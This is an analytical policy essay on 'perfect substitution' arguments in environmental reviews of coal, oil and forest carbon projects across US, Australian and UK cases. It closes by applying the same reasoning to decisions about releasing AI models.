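The Council on Environmental Quality had set the detailed rules for these reviews since 1978. An interim rule removing them took effect on 11 April 2025, according to the White House's *CEQ Fixes Decades-Long Permitting Failure Through Deregulation* (2026). The Council's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) made the removal final on 8 January 2026. The law firm Pillsbury explains that the Council had concluded it had no authority to bind other agencies, and that each agency's own procedures are now the main framework.

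The no-action alternative survived because Congress had written it into the Act itself in 2023. The amended Act requires agencies to analyse any environmental harm from not going ahead with a proposal, so the review formally considers the claim that refusal would make matters worse. The Act also limits the alternatives to feasible ones that meet the proposal's purpose and need, so the wording of the purpose matters more.

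The Supreme Court then made reviews harder to challenge. The case, summarised in the Environmental Law Reporter's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025), concerned an 88-mile railway in Utah's oil-producing Uinta Basin. A lower court had faulted the review for omitting effects of the drilling and refining that the railway would serve. The Supreme Court ruled 8–0 that agencies need not study projects separate in time and place from the one under review, and that courts owe agencies substantial deference. According to Linklaters' *SCOTUS Unanimously Limits Judicial Review and Narrows the Scope of NEPA*, this deference extends to an agency's choice of alternatives. A court is therefore less likely to reject a narrow statement of purpose today than in 1997. Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision* adds that a court need not always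 cancel an approval while the agency corrects a faulty review.

### Perfect substitution in Wyoming

The leading American ruling on substitution predates these changes. In 2010 the Bureau of Land Management (BLM), which leases federal land for mining, finished its review of four coal tracts in Wyoming's Powder River Basin. The tracts held about two billion tons of coal and would keep one existing mine open for about four more years and another for about nine. Those two mines produced about a fifth of the country's coal. Burning the coal from the new leases would release about 382 million tons of carbon dioxide a year, or around 6% of US emissions in 2008.

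BLM nevertheless concluded that refusing the leases would not reduce national emissions, because other mines would supply the same amount of coal. It based this assumption, known as perfect substitution, on forecasts that demand for electricity would grow and that coal would remain the largest source. It also predicted that the replacement coal would be "more costly, less environmentally compliant", much as an AI developer predicts that its rival would be less safe.

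In *WildEarth Guardians v. United States Bureau of Land Management* (2017), the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that BLM's conclusion that other mines would replace the coal was arbitrary. BLM had not examined how much coal other mines had, how fast they could extract it or how much more it would cost. The court added that the conclusion would have been irrational even with better data, because it contradicted basic principles of supply and demand. If the cheapest coal disappears, the price rises, and power companies switch some of their generation to other fuels. A government forecast that BLM had cited for other purposes included a high-cost scenario in which coal was 52% more expensive in 2030 than in the main forecast and the country used 16% less of it.

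BLM replied that growing demand for electricity would outweigh the effect of higher prices. But BLM confused total coal use with the difference the leases would make to it. Coal use could rise whether or not BLM granted the leases and still be lower without them.

The environmental groups had given BLM no data of their own during the review, but the Tenth Circuit still expected BLM to support its assumption. The court did not require any particular economic model or rule that no substitution would occur. It ordered BLM to revise the review but left the leases in place, partly because companies were already mining three of the four tracts. BLM could have granted the leases again after a proper comparison, since NEPA lets an agency choose the more harmful option if it discloses rational reasons. E&E News' *Court spurns BLM’s ‘irrational’ approach to climate review* called the decision the first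 major one from a federal appeals court to address perfect substitution directly.

Three years later, in *Center for Biological Diversity v. Bernhardt* (2020), the Ninth Circuit rejected a more sophisticated version of the argument. The federal agency for offshore energy had used a market model to compare emissions with and without Liberty, an Alaskan oil project. It concluded that emissions would be higher without the project, because oil produced abroad under weaker standards would replace Liberty's. But the model left out the drop in foreign oil consumption that higher prices would cause if Liberty weren't built. The court overturned the approval because the agency had neither estimated this drop nor adequately explained why it couldn't.

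Courts might defer more to both agencies after Seven County, although an agency must still explain its conclusions reasonably. An agency might also try to avoid the question by arguing that the power stations that burn the coal are separate projects.

### How much other suppliers replace

Replacement depends on two elasticities, which measure how strongly suppliers and buyers respond to price. Suppose a mine withholds a small amount of coal and the price rises slightly. For each 1% rise, other mines increase their output by *s* per cent and buyers reduce their use by *d* per cent. The extra output and the reduced use must together make up for the missing coal, so

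share replaced = *s* / (*s* + *d*)

The forecast in the Wyoming case implies that *d* is about 0.3, because it pairs a 52% higher price with 16% lower use. If *s* is 2, an invented figure, other mines would replace about 87 of every 100 tons withheld, and the remaining 13 would stay unburned.

The Wyoming leases were too large for this formula to be exact, but 13% of their emissions would be about 50 million tons of carbon dioxide a year. Gas-fired power stations emit roughly half as much as coal-fired ones for the same electricity. If gas made up the whole shortfall, emissions would still fall by about 25 million tons a year, compared with BLM's estimate of effectively zero.

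Refusing a mine can raise total emissions if a large share of its output is replaced from a dirtier source. Leaving aside emissions from other fuels, this happens only if the share replaced, multiplied by the replacement's emissions relative to the original's, is greater than 1. *d* is 0.3 throughout the table.

| Response of other mines (*s*) | Share replaced | How much dirtier the replacement must be before refusal raises emissions |
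|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63% | 60% |
| 2 | 87% | 15% |
| 10 | 97% | 3% |

This is the same kind of break-even calculation as the one for displacement between two AI developers. The argument for going ahead holds only if the replacement would be nearly complete or much worse than what it replaces.

A 2019 report by the UN Environment Programme estimated that each barrel of oil left undeveloped in one region reduces world consumption by 0.2 to 0.6 barrels over the longer term, which means other producers replace 40% to 80% of it. In a 2014 study of the proposed Keystone XL pipeline from Canada, Peter Erickson and Michael Lazarus estimated that each extra barrel produced would raise world consumption by about 0.6 barrels, at the top of that range. Leaving a barrel in the ground would raise emissions only if the substitute oil were more than 25% more polluting at 80% replacement, or more than 150%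 more polluting at 40% replacement. Few substitutes could be that much worse, because most of a barrel's emissions come from burning it, regardless of who produced it.

The Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank in London, calls the UN estimate "nonsense". It argues that restricting Western supply would raise the price and make drilling profitable in places like the Arctic and the deep sea. This is a good reason to expect a lot of replacement, but estimates based on elasticities already include new production elsewhere, and the higher price would also lead some buyers to use less. The Institute's argument could justify a figure near the top of the UN range, or above it, but not 100%.

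Replacement approaches 100% when other suppliers can produce much more at almost the same cost, or when buyers will pay nearly any price. It could also do so if a cartel with enough spare capacity were determined to hold the price steady. It is lower when remaining deposits are expensive, when transport is difficult, or when buyers can easily switch to something else. Since suppliers and buyers can adapt more over a decade than over a month, a long-term estimate may be higher or lower than a short-term one.

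### Rulings in Australia and Britain

Australian authorities often accepted the substitution argument. Envlaw, a website on Australian environmental law, calls it the "Drug Dealers Defence" and lists eight disputes between 2005 and 2018 in which the federal government or the courts accepted some version of it. In one, over the Alpha coal mine, the Queensland courts accepted that power stations would burn just as much coal from elsewhere if the state refused the mine.

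The NSW Land and Environment Court (2019) rejected the argument that other mines would replace Rocky Hill, a proposed mine that would have produced 21 million tonnes of coal, mostly for steelmaking. An expert for the developer, Gloucester Resources, predicted that without Australian coal, investors would open mines in countries such as India and Indonesia. Emissions could then rise, because those mines might operate under weaker environmental rules. The judge, Brian Preston, found no evidence about supply, demand and prices to support this. He also thought other countries might follow Australia's lead and refuse new mines, so their decisions could not be treated as fixed.

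The judgment is in some tension with itself. Preston found that other Australian mines could meet the demand, so production was unlikely to move abroad and the steel industry didn't need Rocky Hill. But if those mines would dig more coal to fill the gap, some substitution would occur. The finding therefore counts much less against the claim that other coal would replace Rocky Hill's than against the claim that the replacement would be dirtier.

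Preston also objected in principle, writing that a mine's unacceptable environmental impact doesn't become acceptable because a "hypothetical and uncertain" alternative might cause the same impact. This resembles the philosophical objection to excusing an act because someone else would do it. It is less clear whether he would have objected if the alternative had been certain.

The NSW Land and Environment Court held that the mine's planning, visual and social impacts were reason enough to refuse it, and treated its emissions as a further reason, so substitution did not decide the case on its own. Walker (2019), in *Gloucester Resources Limited v Minister for Planning*, points out that the ruling was a decision on the merits. Preston could therefore weigh the evidence and decide for himself whether the mine should go ahead, whereas the American judges could only review how BLM had reached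 its decision.

The UK Supreme Court commented on substitution in *R (Finch) v Surrey County Council* (2024) but did not have to rule on it. Surrey's council had approved oil production at Horse Hill after a review that covered emissions from the site but not from burning the oil. In the majority judgment, Lord Leggatt wrote that leaving oil in the ground does not cause a corresponding increase in production elsewhere, and cited the UN estimate. But the court decided the case on causation. According to the court's summary, three of the five judges held that the burning was an effect of the project because everyone agreed it was inevitable and its emissions were easy to estimate. The two dissenters thought such emissions were a matter for national policy, not for a local council.

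The High Court addressed substitution directly three months later. Francis Taylor Building's *A Finch in the coalmine?* (2024) describes the case, which concerned a planned mine at Whitehaven, Cumbria, that would supply coal for steelmaking. The developer, West Cumbria Mining, argued that its coal would replace American coal almost perfectly, so the review didn't need to count the emissions from burning it. The judge, David Holgate, called this absurd, because the review would then examine neither the emissions nor the claim that something offset them.

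Holgate considered the emissions from burning the Whitehaven coal separately from whether it would replace American coal. Burning the coal was an inevitable result of mining it, but nobody had established that an equal amount of American coal would stay in the ground. The minister who approved the mine had either found only partial substitution or reached no consistent view, so he couldn't conclude that emissions would not rise. The court cancelled the permission. The law firm King & Spalding notes that the developer would have had to show nearly perfect substitution, and expects few other developers to manage it.

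Neither Australia nor Britain has settled how to treat substitution arguments. In September 2019, a planning commission in New South Wales rejected both the Bylong coal mine and the substitution argument made for it. In 2024, however, the Federal Court dismissed an appeal against a federal minister's assessments of two coal projects. The minister had accepted that other coal would probably take their place. In Britain, developers must now assess the emissions from burning the fuel they extract, but the government can still approve the project. *Waiting or Pushing?* (Hilson, 2026) reports that the energy secretary agreed to consent being granted for the Jackdaw gas field on 19 October 2026.

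### Forest carbon credits

Like mining companies, developers of forest carbon projects gain from a pessimistic forecast of what would happen without their project. These projects sell credits for deforestation they claim to have prevented, and companies buy the credits to offset their own emissions. The number of credits depends on the gap between the forest loss predicted without the project and the loss that occurs. Until recently, developers usually made that prediction themselves, under rules that gave them considerable choice.

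Suppose a developer predicts that 1,000 hectares of forest would be lost without its project, and 200 are lost with it. The developer can sell credits for the other 800. If similar unprotected forest lost only 250 hectares over the same period, the project probably saved 50 hectares, about 6% of the 800 it claimed.

Thales West and colleagues made this kind of comparison in a 2020 study of 12 projects in the Brazilian Amazon. For each project they built a synthetic control, a combination of similar areas weighted so that its past forest loss closely followed the project's. The developers' baselines consistently predicted more deforestation than the controls experienced. Part of the reason was that deforestation across the Brazilian Amazon had fallen by more than 80% between 2004 and 2012, largely because of government policy. Developers who projected earlier rates forward therefore overstated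 the danger and could claim credit for a national decline.

A larger study by West and colleagues, published in *Science* in 2023, covered 26 projects in six countries. Only eight showed some evidence of reducing deforestation, and by less than they had claimed. The 18 projects with enough information to compare credits with results had expected to generate up to 89 million credits by 2020, but West and colleagues estimated that only 5.4 million, or 6%, represented real reductions.

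Verra, the largest certifier of these credits, replied that synthetic controls can miss local causes of deforestation, such as a new road near the project. In a detailed rebuttal, a group led by Edward Mitchard, who co-founded a company that maps forests for the carbon market, argued that the satellite data were unreliable in some regions and that several control areas were poor matches. These are reasonable grounds for doubting the exact figure of 6%. Data errors alone would not necessarily explain why the developers' baselines were so often too high, although poorly matched controls could account for some of the gap.

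Alejandro Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues (2022) found larger benefits. They compared 40 projects with matched plots of forest and estimated that deforestation was 47% lower in the projects during their first five years. The projects may therefore have protected a good deal of forest while still selling too many credits. In 2023 Verra introduced a method that replaces developers' own forecasts with baselines derived from data for a whole region. It allocates the region's expected forest loss according to local risk.

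### Applying the rules to AI releases

Several of these rules could be applied to AI releases. A developer could publish its comparison before deciding, including options such as delay and limited access, and let outsiders challenge it. It could report the full risk from its own model before subtracting anything for a rival's model, as Holgate required for coal. To claim that its release added no risk, it would need evidence that rivals would create nearly all of the same danger anyway. Verra's reform suggests that someone other than the developer should forecast what rivals would do.

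A mining company can stop digging while an agency corrects its review, but an open-weight model would need a sound review before release. American environmental review applies only when a federal agency funds, approves or carries out a project, and AI companies normally don't need federal approval to launch a model.

The harm from a model is also harder to predict than the emissions from a barrel of oil. The Finch majority contrasted oil with steel, which has so many possible uses that a planning authority might reasonably decide it couldn't estimate the resulting emissions. A general-purpose AI model is more like steel. Its developer can test for particular dangers but cannot reliably estimate the total harm.

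Replacement also works differently for software. Every extra ton from another mine has to be dug, usually at rising cost, whereas anyone can copy a downloadable model almost for free. If such a model already provides an ability, replacement could be nearly complete among people able to run the model. If only one company has a dangerous ability, rivals can't replace it until they have built their own version, so the share replaced starts near zero. That share may then rise within weeks or months, as it did after Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview.

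The quality of the replacement can also vary far more for AI than for fossil fuels. One barrel of oil is rarely twice as polluting as another, but a model without safeguards might be ten times as dangerous as a protected one. In that case, withholding the protected model would raise the risk even if the unprotected one replaced only a fifth of its use. This could make the argument for release stronger for AI than for coal, but only if the developer can show that its safeguards make that much difference.

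Substitution in the coal market also has limits that don't apply to AI. When a mine adds coal, the price falls and other mines tend to produce a little less. This displacement normally offsets between zero and 100% of the added coal. An AI release can instead speed rivals up, as Anthropic acknowledges its own work does. If that effect is large enough, the release increases the supply of rival systems, and displacement is negative.
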